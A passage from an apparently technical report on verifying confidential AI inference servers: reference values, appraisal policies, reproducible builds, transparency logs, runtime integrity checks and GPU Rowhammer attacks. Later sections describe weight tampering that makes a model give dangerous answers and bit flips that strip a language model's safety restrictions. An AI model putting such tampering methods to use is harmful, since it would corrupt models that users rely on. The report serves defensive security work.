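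Before a verifier accepts a measurement, someone has to match the hash to a known release and judge whether that release is safe. Matching is mostly bookkeeping, though there is a lot of it. Most verifiers leave the safety judgment, which is harder, to the vendor.

### Reference values and signed manifests

The quickest way to get reference values is to start a machine that seems healthy and copy its measurements. If that machine already has malicious firmware, a verifier using the copied values will accept the same firmware on other machines. The company can also calculate the values from the files, as CENSUS did for RTMR1, but it needs the files, and for firmware it didn't build, it usually depends on the vendor.

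Vendors publish reference values in signed manifests. The Trusted Computing Group's format is the Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM), which identifies a release, lists its measurements and, for PCs, can include a complete reference event log. NVIDIA's RIM service supplies these manifests for its GPUs. The Internet Engineering Task Force's CoRIM (Concise Reference Integrity Manifest) is a compact binary format for the same purpose. Each CoRIM statement describes a component and gives its expected measurements, so a verifier can combine statements from a chip maker, a board maker and a software company.

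The signature on a manifest shows who published the values. It stays valid after somebody finds a flaw in the release, so the verifier has to learn about flaws some other way. Manifests also cover code better than settings, because a vendor can't know which settings each customer will choose.

### Appraisal policies

An appraisal policy is the set of rules by which a verifier turns measurements into a decision. Intel's *Unified Extensible Firmware Interface (UEFI) event logs* (2024) includes a short one for a confidential virtual machine on Microsoft's Azure cloud:

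- MRTD must equal the value that begins 89b65df5.
- The security version of Intel's TDX module must equal 4.
- The event log must contain an entry for PCR 7 in which secure boot is on.

The secure boot rule depends on the MRTD rule. It checks PCR 7, which belongs to a virtual TPM, so the company first needs to know whose software implements that TPM. According to Intel, Azure ties its virtual TPM to TDX, so an MRTD with the expected value shows that the expected virtual TPM recorded the measurements.

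The sample is meant to teach the syntax, and a real policy would need more care. For example, its security version rule rejects version 5, even though Intel raises that number when it fixes a security flaw. Requiring version 4 or higher would avoid this.

The secure boot rule is too loose because one matching entry anywhere in the log satisfies it. If a machine started with secure boot off, an intruder with administrator rights could extend PCR 7 with a second entry recording secure boot as on, and the log would still replay correctly. A stricter rule would reject any log with conflicting entries, or count only entries made before the firmware's separator.

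Replaying a log confirms the hashes in it, but not the readable text beside them. An attacker could leave the hash of the secure boot setting alone and change the text from "off" to "on". The verifier therefore has to hash the text and compare the result with the hash in the entry.

### One firmware update, checked two ways

The toy example from earlier shows why most policies read the log at all. The firmware, bootloader and kernel had the measurements 120, 45 and 300, and the register ended at 212. Suppose the vendor fixes a flaw and the new firmware measures 121:

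$$H(0, 121) = 70, \qquad H(70, 45) = 948, \qquad H(948, 300) = 597$$

A verifier that accepts only 212 now rejects both the patched machine and the machine with the malicious bootloader, which ended at 739, and it can't tell which one has the problem. A verifier that reads the log sees that only the first entry has changed on the patched machine, finds 121 in the vendor's new manifest, and accepts the machine. On the other machine, it finds a bootloader that measures 46, which no manifest lists.

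Reading the log also lets a verifier ignore entries that vary between healthy machines while still checking the register's other entries, as described in Intel's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) event logs* (2024).

Exact matching also scales badly. During a rollout, each of the 21 firmware entries on a DGX B300 might be at either the old or the new version. The verifier would need 2,097,152 acceptable values if a single value covered all the entries, but only 42 if it checked each entry separately.

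Exact values still suit a small image that one team builds and replaces as a whole. Nothing in such an image should vary, so the verifier should reject any measurement that differs.

### Retiring old versions

After every patch, the verifier needs to accept a new value and stop accepting the old one. Teams rarely forget to add the new value, because patched machines would fail verification without it. Forgetting to remove the old value causes no visible failure, but an attacker can then install the flawed version and pass verification, because its signature and reference value are still valid.

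AI has made this more urgent by finding flaws faster. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). These fixes produce fewer than 1,400 new reference values, because they cover all of Microsoft's products, many of which no server measures at startup, and one monthly release combines many fixes. The surge matters more for old reference values, because attackers can compare a patched program with its predecessor to locate the flaw. A build that was acceptable in September may therefore have dozens of publicly known weaknesses by November.

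Many verifiers use a version floor so that they don't have to list every build. The vendor gives each release a security version number and raises it only when a release fixes a security flaw. The rule is then

$$\text{accept} \iff \text{valid vendor signature} \;\wedge\; v \ge v_{\min} \;\wedge\; h \notin R$$

where $v$ is the security version, $v_{\min}$ is the floor, $h$ is the measurement and $R$ is a list of revoked builds. The list handles a bad release that is newer than the floor. The version number has to come from something the machine can't falsify. On AMD processors, for instance, the signing key itself depends on the firmware versions.

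A floor lets the verifier accept a patch on the day it appears, without anyone updating a list. But it also means the company accepts every future build that the vendor signs, including one that the vendor makes under pressure for a single customer. A floor may be reasonable for a power supply's firmware, but it is a poor rule for the program that decrypts the prompts.

The verifier's owner also has to decide when to raise the minimum accepted version. If each DGX B300 takes 1 hour 49 minutes to update, an operator who updates 1,000 of them in groups of 50 needs at least 36 hours. Raising the minimum on the first morning would cut off most of the fleet from its keys. Intel notes that a machine doesn't measure a new kernel until it restarts, so even a server with the patch installed can correctly fail the check because it is still running the old kernel.

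### From a hash to readable source

Vendor manifests and version floors both ultimately require the verifier to trust the vendor. For the software that handles weights and prompts, Pattern Labs and Anthropic argue that every party should be able to audit the source code. An audit helps only if the measured program was built from that source. Whoever builds the program, or an intruder in the build system, could add a few lines to the source first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk which showed that developers were downloading build tools for SGX enclaves over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced the tools.

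The strongest remedy is a reproducible build, in which anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets the same file. One party publishes the program, the others build their own copies, and everyone compares hashes. Ordinary builds fail this test because compilers insert the time or the name of the developer's folder, and packaging tools store files in whatever order the disk returns them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that the requirement applies to each step. A reproducible program still gets a new measurement if the tool that packs it into a container adds the current date.

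Nobody has made reproducible builds routine for a whole confidential virtual machine. *OpenPcc* (2026), which describes an open prototype of a private AI service, notes that tools exist for reproducing each layer. Combining them so that independent builders get the same final TDX measurement is still unsolved at production scale.

Build provenance is a record, signed by a build service, of the source version it used, the tools it ran and the hash of the result. A customer who checks the record doesn't need to rebuild the program but has to trust the build service. SLSA, a widely used framework, grades how well such a service resists tampering. Without provenance or a reproducible build, auditors can compare the compiled program with its source using binary analysis tools, but this takes skilled work for each release.

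### Public logs of approved builds

A provider could publish clean source and a matching hash but run a different build for one journalist and send that journalist's device a different reference value. The journalist's checks would all pass, and nobody else would ever see the second value.

A transparency log makes this hard to hide. The provider must add the hash of every approved build to a public list from which nobody can delete entries, and each user's device refuses any measurement that isn't in the list. The log's operator hashes the entries in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one root hash remains. With four entries $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$,

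$$\text{root} = H\big(H(a \,\|\, b) \,\|\, H(c \,\|\, d)\big)$$

To prove that $c$ is in the log, the operator sends $d$ and $H(a \,\|\, b)$, and the device recalculates the root. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. A similar proof shows that a newer root still includes all the older entries.

A dishonest operator could keep two logs and show the journalist the second one. Independent witnesses can prevent this by signing each root they see, if devices accept only roots that enough witnesses have signed.

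The log deters malicious deployments more than it blocks them. The Trusted Computing Group says it stops an operator from deploying a malicious build and hiding it, but doesn't guarantee that anyone inspected the software. Inspection also requires access to the software. If the log contains only hashes, an outsider can see when a new build appeared but not what it does.

### A compiler that hides its own changes

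Reproducible builds leave open the possibility that the compiler itself is compromised. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson described a compiler with two hidden additions. When it compiled the login program, it made that program accept a secret password. When it compiled its own source code, it inserted both additions into the new compiler, so they would persist even after being deleted from the source.

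Comparing builds doesn't expose this, because everyone who uses the same compromised compiler gets the same compromised program. The hashes match perfectly.

David A. Wheeler's answer, in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005), uses a second, unrelated compiler $T$ to test a suspect compiler $A$ whose source is $s$:

$$C_1 = T(s), \qquad C_2 = C_1(s), \qquad \text{then check whether } C_2 = A$$

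$C_1$ contains different bytes from $A$ because a different compiler produced it, but it should behave as the source $s$ prescribes. Compiling $s$ with $C_1$ should therefore produce the same file, $C_2$, as compiling it with an $A$ that doesn't contain the trap. If $C_2$ and $A$ are identical, $A$ matches its source, unless $T$ contains the same trap. $T$ can be slow and old-fashioned, so the tester has many compilers to choose from. Wheeler later applied the method to GCC, a large and widely used compiler.

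The test requires reproducible compilation and the compiler's full source. It can't find a backdoor written openly in the source, and it assumes the computer running the test is honest. Much of the firmware in an AI server is closed-source, so customers can't use the test on it. Thompson's argument still holds for that firmware, and customers rely on the vendor.

### What Apple and Google let outsiders check

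Several companies now run AI services that apply some of these methods to users' prompts. These services differ most in who vouches for the hardware and how much of the software an outsider can obtain.

| Service | Who vouches for the hardware | What outsiders can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Private Cloud Compute, Apple's own servers | Apple | Software images, part of the source, and a virtual copy of a server |
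| Apple Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | At least two independent vendors for critical parts | Apple has promised all binaries, research tools and access to live servers |
| Google Private AI Compute | AMD for the processors, Google for the AI chips | Hashes of the server programs, as of the November 2025 audit |
| Meta Private Processing | AMD and NVIDIA | Hashes of approved images in a third party's log |
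| OpenPcc (prototype) | Intel and NVIDIA | The prototype's source code |

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Before the phone sends anything, it checks that the server's measurements match software in a public log. Researchers can download the same software and run it in a virtual machine.

A researcher at the security company Sentry used that virtual machine to find a flaw in the program that sets up a server at startup. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's activity data to an outside machine. Apple paid $150,000 for the discovery. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), lists the flaw as fixed in release 5E290.3 and states that an attacker would need a privileged position on the network. The flawed program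 was part of the software that Apple had approved and published, so a match in the log gave a phone no warning of the flaw. An outsider found it using a copy of the software, which is a good argument for publishing more than hashes.

*OpenPcc* raises two objections to Apple's original design. Outsiders can't rebuild the software, because Apple keeps much of the source and the build process private. Apple also makes the chips, certifies them and runs the service, so the signature a user relies on to check Apple's claims comes from Apple itself.

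Apple's move onto rented hardware partly answers the second objection. *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, from June 2026, describes servers in Google's data centres with Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. Any component that could leak user data if compromised must attest through at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of every machine in the fleet, which should make it harder to add a tampered server unnoticed. It treats the host's firmware and operating system as part of the trusted computing base (TCB), which an ordinary confidential virtual machine would not, and publishes them along with everything else. Some of this was still planned in June, as Apple said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

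Google's Private AI Compute does the same job for Pixel phones, but the phone's trust in the server is less direct. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 100-person-day review that Google commissioned from the consultancy NCC Group. In the system reviewed, the phone encrypts its request to a long-lived public key. A key store uses the matching private key only for a server that has a token from Borg Prime, Google's central system for managing its computers. Borg Prime issues the token after checking the server's attestation against what Google calls "internal reference values". The phone therefore relies on Google's verifier, whereas an iPhone consults a public log.

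The review rated three of its 11 findings as medium risk, four as low and four as informational. Two of the medium findings would let an attacker overload a server. The third concerns privacy, because someone inside Google might work out who had sent a request by comparing the times of two steps. Google said that it was addressing the overload problems and that the volume of traffic makes the timing attack difficult. Google also said it had fixed a log-checking tool that repeated whatever text it received and so could have displayed a fake approval. The report's table still lists all 11 findings as "Reported".

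In their audit, Anderson and colleagues found that checking whether a component was compromised required access to Google's internal systems, so only Google and people it admits could do it. The instructions for tracing a program back to its source didn't explain how to recognise a genuine approval key, so a program approved with an attacker's key would have passed. Some configuration files that affect security may also have been missing from the log. The auditors conclude that the design protects users well against a rogue employee, and that outsiders won't see user data "unless Google, as a whole organization, decides to do so".

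Google said in the same report that it planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence and the programs. In September 2026, Google DeepMind's *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* announced a layer that keeps users' data between sessions. One protection cited in the 2025 review was that servers never write user data to storage, so the review's conclusions don't apply to the new layer.

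### Meta and the smaller providers

Meta's Private Processing handles AI features in WhatsApp. In Meta's published design, the app compares a server's measurements with a ledger that a third party runs. The relay flaw described earlier affected this system, and an outside review by Trail of Bits found a different weakness in how it hides users' identities.

Requests pass through a relay that removes the user's network address, and the app encrypts them with a key from Meta's server. A malicious server could give each user a different key and use it to identify who sent each request. *private ai clouds are the future of inference* points out that the relay protocol's standard requires a defence against this, which Meta had left out. A transparency log can protect keys as well as program hashes. Apple publishes its keys in its log, so users can confirm that everyone receives the same ones.

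A survey of smaller providers, *Is private inference real yet?*, describes a case where a correct measurement did not protect customers. In May 2026, one provider's servers were running a development image with a setting that let the operator log in remotely. The setting was in a measured script, so the evidence was accurate and the hash matched. The survey concludes that no check on the customer's side can fix this. Another provider did better by recording each hash change on a public blockchain, and its recommended client refuses to connect after a change until somebody has reviewed and approved the new version.

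Anthropic has published the design paper with Pattern Labs but has not released a service built on it. OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing in August 2026. It lets OpenAI watch for risky activity while discarding a customer's data immediately, according to *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026). A customer can verify that the data is discarded only if the servers also attest to the software that discards it. Tetali argues for combining safety checks with remote attestation in this way in *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk from inside OpenAI. Microsoft previewed confidential inference for Whisper, a speech-recognition model, in 2024, and rents out confidential virtual machines on which customers can build their own services.

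### The OpenPcc prototype and its overhead

OpenPcc is an attempt to provide a similar service on hardware anyone can buy. The prototype runs Llama-3 8B, a small language model, in a TDX virtual machine with one H100. It uses Intel's composite attestation, which produces a token that also covers the server's public key. The user's own software checks this token before encrypting the prompt.

Each full attestation took about 2.03 seconds once the system was warm, but many requests can share one token. With $N$ requests per token, the cost of each is roughly

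$$\text{attestation time per request} \approx \frac{2032}{N} + 1.53 \ \text{ms}$$

so it falls to 21.9 milliseconds for 100 requests and 3.6 for 1,000. The researchers then compared the complete system with the same model behind the same gateway with the hardware protections off. Across 16 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, the median delay before the first word rose by 6.73%, and the median speed after that fell by 3.78%. A single short prompt suffered most, with a 28.9% longer delay. These figures support the claim that checking evidence adds little to the cost of running a model.

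OpenPcc's prototype does not yet support all of the paper's security claims. The paper's comparison of existing systems gives OpenPcc full marks for reproducible builds and user anonymity, but the paper lists a reproducible image, a public log and the relay that would hide users' addresses as future work. The prototype starts from an ordinary Debian Linux image.

The prototype's appraisal policy is also loose. The client accepts a processor whose status is "OutOfDate", meaning it lacks security updates Intel has already released. The paper names only one software measurement among the prototype's checks, MRTD, which covers the virtual firmware. If the client checks nothing else, a machine with the right firmware but altered model-serving software would pass. The policy would have to include the runtime registers before the law firm could rely on it.

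### Attesting to properties instead of hashes

The law firm wants to know that the operator can't log in and that the server doesn't store prompts, not whether a hash begins with 89b65df5. Sadeghi and Stüble (2004), in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*, proposed that machines should prove such properties directly.

In the usual version of property-based attestation, a certifier examines a build and signs a statement that software with this hash has a certain property. The machine then presents the statement with its evidence. The verifier's policy names the property instead of the hash, so it doesn't have to change when the software is patched. Some protocols let the machine prove that it has a valid statement without revealing the hash. This hides the exact software version from attackers and prevents a service from turning away customers merely because they use a competitor's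 operating system.

The work moves to the certifier, who has to examine each new build. If all 21 firmware entries on a DGX B300 changed every month, the certifier would have to do 252 examinations a year for one model of server. The certifier also becomes part of the TCB, since a careless or bribed one can approve anything. When somebody finds a flaw in a build, the certifier must withdraw its statement quickly, because a verifier that never sees the hash can't block the bad version itself.

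Defining the property is often the hardest part. Checking that secure boot is on is easy, and Intel's sample policy already does this. Confirming that no administrator can log in requires reading the whole image carefully. Verifying that the server doesn't leak prompts would require either a mathematical proof about a large amount of code or an auditor's opinion. Most verifiers use simple properties, such as a minimum version or a secure boot setting, for the parts they can't inspect, and exact hashes for the small program that handles the secrets.

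## What can change after the measurement is taken

A server can pass every check described so far and be under an attacker's control an hour later, with its measurements unchanged. The measurements describe the code when it was loaded, but the customer depends on what is in memory when a prompt arrives. Security engineers call this the gap between time of check and time of use.

### One morning on an inference server

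An inference server runs a trained model to answer requests. Suppose the company's rented server has this morning:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The server starts. Firmware, kernel and serving program all match audited builds. |
| 9:03 | The key server checks the evidence and sends the decryption key. |
| 9:10 | The weights are in GPU memory, and the law firm sends its first prompt. |
| 10:10 | An attacker sends a malformed request that exploits a memory bug in the serving program. The attacker's code now runs inside that program. |
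| 10:11 | The code starts copying prompts to an outside address. |
| 10:30 | The law firm requests new evidence. The nonce, signature and measurements all pass. |

The 10:30 evidence is accurate. A PCR changes only when software sends the TPM a new measurement. The attacker's code arrived inside a network request, which nothing hashed, so in the toy example the register would still hold 212. A TEE doesn't help, because the attacker's code is inside the protected region, where memory encryption also hides it from the host's monitoring software.

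Model servers do have flaws this serious. In August 2026, the security company Oasis disclosed one in NemoClaw, NVIDIA's software for running AI agents more safely. According to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia NemoClaw flaw let attackers poison the model* (2026), one visit to a malicious website could give an attacker full control of the model server on a developer's machine.

Several methods keep checking a machine after startup:

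| Method | What it checks | When |
|---|---|---|
| Integrity Measurement Architecture | Files | Before the machine uses them |
| Verified disk | Blocks of a read-only disk | Whenever the kernel reads them from the disk |
| Repeated attestation | Whatever the registers have recorded | At intervals |
| Kernel memory check | The kernel's code and important tables | Usually at intervals |
| Control-flow attestation | The path a program takes through its code | While the program runs |

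### Files and disks

Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) extends measured boot to files the machine uses after boot. Before a program runs or a kernel module loads, the kernel hashes the file, adds the hash to a list and extends PCR 10. A policy determines which files this covers. GyroidOS, an operating system built around containers, uses PCR 10 for kernel modules and PCR 11 for container images. It sends both lists with the TPM's quote so the verifier can look up each hash. A verifier usually can't expect a fixed value in PCR 10, because Linux starts many programs in parallel and their order varies.

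If the attacker had saved a new program to disk at 10:10 and run it, IMA could have recorded the program's hash before it ran, and nobody could have removed that hash from PCR 10. But IMA doesn't check code that exists only in the serving program's memory. An attacker who then takes over the kernel can also stop IMA from recording anything else. The verifier then receives a list that no longer grows, as it would from a healthy server that has loaded everything it needs.

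IMA normally rehashes a file only if the file has changed, so most of the delay comes at startup. Hashing 8 GB of software at 2 GB per second takes 4 seconds.

*Subverting Linux' Integrity Measurement Architecture* (Bohling, Mueller and colleagues, 2020) shows that a malicious disk can get around IMA. The disk supplies the approved file when the kernel hashes it. When the kernel later drops its copy to free memory and reads the file again, the disk supplies different contents. IMA doesn't repeat the hash, because the kernel has detected no write to the file. This matters for confidential virtual machines because the operator supplies their disks.

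A read-only verified disk prevents this. With Linux's dm-verity, the builder hashes every 4 KB block of the disk into the same kind of tree that a transparency log uses, and the startup measurements can cover the tree's root hash. The kernel checks each block against the tree when reading it from the disk and refuses any block that doesn't match. For 400 GB of weights, the tree takes up about 3.15 GB, less than 1% extra. But dm-verity doesn't protect the copy in memory and can't cover the writable disks that hold downloads and temporary files.

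### Repeated attestation and memory scans

Requesting a new quote every few minutes would not reveal the 10:10 attack, because the attack left the registers unchanged. Repeated attestation helps when something on the machine keeps measuring, as IMA does. Even a verifier that checks once a day can then learn about a program that ran for one second, but by then the program may have copied the weights.

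Memory scans leave no such record of what happened between them, so an attacker can clean up before the next one. If a scan runs every $T$ seconds and an attack lasts $d$ seconds, starting at a random moment, the chance that a scan takes place during the attack is

$$p = \min(1, d/T)$$

If a scan runs every 10 minutes, the probability $p$ that it catches a one-minute attack is 10%. An attacker who can tell when the next scan is due can lower $p$.

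Kernel memory checks compare the kernel's code, and the tables it uses to find its own functions, with known-good copies. They can detect many rootkits, which are malicious programs that hide by redirecting those functions. The checks must allow for legitimate changes, because Linux rewrites parts of its own code as it runs, for example to turn tracing on. A rootkit can evade them by changing only ordinary data, such as the record of which user a program belongs to.

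Invary, a company that sells runtime integrity checks, argues that a compromised system can manipulate its logs and blind its sensors, so an independent verifier should receive evidence of the system's current state. The argument is sound, but it applies equally to a scanner running inside the same kernel. Linux Kernel Runtime Guard is an open-source scanner of this kind, and its developers describe it as bypassable by design.

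On ordinary cloud servers, the scanner can run in the hypervisor, out of the attacker's reach. This doesn't work with a confidential virtual machine, which protects the customer from the operator by preventing the hypervisor from reading its memory. On AMD SEV-SNP, the scanner could instead run at the highest privilege level inside the virtual machine.

### Recording a program's path

Control-flow attestation could detect the 10:10 attack as it happens. Abera, Asokan and colleagues introduced the method in *C-FLAT* (2016) for small devices, with a syringe pump as one example. They divide a program into numbered blocks of instructions, and a protected component records the order in which the blocks run:

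$$P_i = H(P_{i-1} \,\|\, N_i)$$

$N_i$ is the number of the block that has just run, and $P_i$ is the record so far. This applies the same extend rule to a program's path instead of its files.

Suppose the serving program handles a request in four blocks. Block 1 receives it, block 2 checks its length, block 3 copies it into memory and block 4 replies. With the toy hash function from earlier, a normal request produces 532, while an attack that jumps from block 1 straight to block 3 produces 12.

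The verifier has to know which values are acceptable, and this is impractical for a large program. Code with 20 independent yes-or-no decisions has $2^{20}$ (1,048,576) possible paths, and a serving program makes far more decisions. Recording every jump also slows the program.

Control-flow attestation also misses attacks that change only data. An attacker who replaces the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, doesn't need to change the program's path. Altered weights are even harder to detect this way, because most models perform nearly the same multiplications in the same order whatever the weights are. Attesting writes to memory would catch more attacks, since memory attacks usually begin with a write the programmer didn't intend, but a model server writes to memory constantly.

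### Scripts, settings and GPU code

Developers write much serving software in Python. When someone runs a Python script, the kernel may start the Python interpreter, which then reads the script as data. A policy that hashes only programs would record the same approved interpreter for a harmless script and a malicious one. An administrator can extend the policy to every file that privileged programs read, but then the measurement list fills with logs and temporary files that have no reference value. The extended policy can still miss code that arrives over the network and is never saved to a file.

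Linux 6.14, released in 2025, lets an interpreter request a kernel check of a script as if the script were being run directly. This works only if the interpreter's developers have added code to make the request.

Settings can also change after the measurement, since some serving programs accept a new adapter or system prompt while they run. The program could extend a register before it applies each change, but someone has to decide beforehand which settings matter. For the law firm, the setting that turns on prompt logging could matter more than the rest of the configuration.

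Code compiled for the GPU at runtime is even harder to verify. PyTorch, a widely used AI framework, can generate GPU code while the server runs, to suit the exact GPU and the size of the inputs. The compiler may time several versions and keep the fastest, so two identical servers can end up with different code, and a vendor can't publish one reference value for both. The operator can measure the compiler and its inputs instead, or compile everything in advance, put the results on a verified disk and turn runtime compilation off. Compiling in advance makes verification easier but requires a build for each type of GPU.

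### GPUHammer

Hashing the weights as they load shows only that they were correct at that moment. They then stay in the GPU's memory for hours or weeks, and an attacker may be able to change them there without write permission.

Memory chips store bits as small electrical charges arranged in rows. Accessing one row very rapidly can drain charge from a neighbouring row and flip a bit between 0 and 1, an effect known as Rowhammer. Researchers had studied it for years in ordinary computer memory before *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) demonstrated it on a separate GPU. The University of Toronto's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability* describes Lin as a second-year PhD student and Qu as a fourth-year undergraduate, so the attack did not require a large organisation.

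Researchers hammered four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on the RTX A6000, a workstation GPU that some cloud companies also rent out, and none on the A100, a data-centre GPU, or on a laptop RTX 3080.

One flip can do so much damage because of how computers store numbers. The test models used 16-bit weights, each with a sign bit $s$, a five-bit exponent $e$ and a ten-bit fraction $f$. Ordinary values follow the formula

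$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-15} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{1024}\right)$$

Changing the exponent's top bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to $e$, which multiplies the weight by $2^{16}$, or 65,536. A weight of about 0.05 becomes roughly 3,276. Changing the lowest bit of the fraction moves the same weight only from 0.04999 to 0.05002.

ResNet50, an image-recognition model, fell from 80.26% accuracy to 0.08% after one bit flip in a number's exponent. The same flip reduced the average accuracy of five models from 71.26% to 0.08%. These are the worst results from 50 attempts per model, which took about half an hour, but eight attempts were usually enough. Two other flips changed the fraction part of a number instead and never lowered a model's accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

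The attack required the attacker and the victim to take turns on the same GPU, and the victim's software to reuse memory that the attacker had just released. Lin and colleagues point out that NVIDIA's confidential computing mode prevents this version of the attack, because it gives the whole GPU to one virtual machine.

The attack also required error-correcting code (ECC) memory to be off. ECC stores extra bits that let the GPU repair a single flipped bit. It is optional on the A6000, and NVIDIA recommends turning it on. It uses 6.5% of the memory and slowed AI workloads by 3 to 10% in the team's tests.

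An operator would soon notice a model that is wrong 99.9% of the time, but carefully chosen bit flips can have subtler effects. *PrisonBreak* (Coalson et al., 2025) reports that at most 25 flips removed a language model's safety restrictions.

### From damaged weights to control of the server

Attacks published in 2026 used bit flips to take over the whole machine. They targeted the GPU's page tables, which control what memory each program can use. If a flip makes an entry in the attacker's table point to another page table, the attacker can rewrite that table and gain access to all of the GPU's memory.

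In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this on an A6000 with ECC off. They stole cryptographic keys and language-model weights from GPU memory. They also changed one branch in the GPU code of cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced models' accuracy from as much as 80% to 0%. Neither the weights nor the library file on disk had changed, so a verified disk and an IMA entry for that file would both have looked correct.

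The team then used the GPU to attack NVIDIA's driver on the main processor and gained full administrator rights. The server's IOMMU, the hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, was on but did not stop the attack because the driver trusted data that the GPU was allowed to write. A customer with sole use of the GPU could therefore take over the host.

GDDRHammer and GeForge, two other attacks from 2026, reach similar results with the IOMMU off. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) describes both. GDDRHammer corrupts the last level of the page tables, while GeForge corrupts the directory above it. GeForge produced 1,171 bit flips on an RTX 3060 and gained an administrator's command line on the host.

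ECC could still block all these attacks. That changed with Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, who found a way to hammer the target's neighbouring rows much harder while evading the memory's built-in defences. They compare the number of flips on an A6000 with ECC off:

| Attack | Flips per GB | Main result | Protection that was on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | Damaged another user's model | None |
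| GeForge | 18 | Control of the host | None |
| GPUBreach | 45 | Control of the host | IOMMU |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | Control of the host | None |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | Control of the host | ECC in a separate test, and IOMMU in one version |

With this many flips, several sometimes land close together. The A6000's ECC is thought to add one check byte to every 16 bytes of data, so that any two valid combinations of data and check byte differ in at least four bits. After one flip, the original is still the closest valid combination, so the GPU restores it. After two, the GPU can detect the error but can't determine which combination was the original. After three, the closest valid combination may be a different one, in which case the GPU changes the data to the wrong value.

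With ECC on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the GPU unusable until someone reset it. The GPU took about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after such an error, which was long enough for the researchers to take over a host with its IOMMU off. An undetected triple bit flip gave them control even with the IOMMU on. Preparation took about four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

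The H100, B200 and other data-centre GPUs discussed earlier use a different type of memory, HBM, and Lin and colleagues found no flips on the HBM cards they tested. This makes the published attacks a much more immediate problem for workstation GPUs. But the GPUHammer paper cites laboratory tests in which HBM2, an older version, flipped after about 20,000 accesses to a row, compared with 12,300 on the A6000. According to the GPUBreach paper, NVIDIA suggests in its security notice that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs may also be affected.

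An operator can watch for sudden increases in corrected errors, though the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and doesn't record undetected flips. Memory that counts accesses to each row would address the cause of the flips, but existing GPUs would need new hardware to get it.

### The Eclypsium demonstration

An attacker who already controls the server's privileged software can change weights without Rowhammer. On October 29, 2026, the security company Eclypsium published *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, a report made with NVIDIA on what such an attacker could do. It describes a compromise that affects a model's reasoning but isn't visible to traditional security tools.

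Researchers remotely altered a model's weights on an NVIDIA system, the Taipei reporter 何 (2026) wrote in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安*. In one case, the altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan. In another, it advised a patient with chest pain to stay home instead of seeking immediate care. The attack took less than a minute, and users had no sign that anything had changed. Lyngaas (2026), in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, described the work as a hack of the hardware underneath major AI models.

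The attack depends mainly on privileged access rather than on a flaw in the chips. International Business Times' *Hackers may be able to alter AI model infrastructure* (2026) quotes the report as saying that "a sufficiently privileged component" can change weights, adapters or system prompts after verification. The report lists firmware, management processors and other devices as possible starting points. Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that the easiest target is the host, including its operating system, kernel and graphics drivers. According to the report, a small change could make a model write insecure code, such as code that checks certificates less strictly.

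NVIDIA responded that the industry already knew about such scenarios and that strong memory access protections block these routes. This is plausible for an attack from the host, since confidential mode is designed to keep the host out of the GPU's protected memory. The response is less reassuring if the attacker controls the driver or kernel inside the confidential virtual machine, because that software has legitimate access to the GPU.

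Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a platform that checks GPUs, servers and management controllers in AI data centres. NVIDIA announced its own security platform around the same time. Two independent hardware security experts endorsed the findings, which supports the claim that the attack is possible. However, two striking answers don't show how reliably an attacker could steer a model on other subjects without damaging it.

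Geller says the findings call for safeguards at the leading AI developers and oversight by the businesses that use their models. Operators can check the firmware and drivers of every component that can reach GPU memory, keep checking them after startup, and restrict access to that memory.

They can also hash the weights again in GPU memory and compare the result with a hash taken just after loading. Both hashes have to cover the weights in the form the GPU stores, because serving software often converts them or splits them across several GPUs. The check also relies on the driver and the GPU's hashing code, which the same attacker may control. With less effort, they can send the model fixed test questions and compare its answers with earlier ones. That would expose the collapse of ResNet50 immediately, but it would catch the changed Taiwan forecast only if one of the questions was about Taiwan.

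## Physical and low-level attacks on the hardware that signs the evidence

The company's key server accepts a quote because a key inside a genuine processor signed it. All the checks described so far assume that this key stays inside the processor and that the processor signs the true measurements. Someone who can open the server or controls its firmware may be able to break either assumption. They could then produce false evidence with a valid signature, the right nonce and the expected measurements, and the key server would send them the decryption key.

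### What memory encryption promises and omits

Probing a processor's internal circuits is difficult, but main memory is on separate modules that plug into the motherboard. An attacker can insert an interposer, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module to watch or alter the traffic. Wilke's (2025) doctoral thesis on these systems describes the usual expectation that access restrictions in the processor keep out hostile software and memory encryption keeps out physical attackers.

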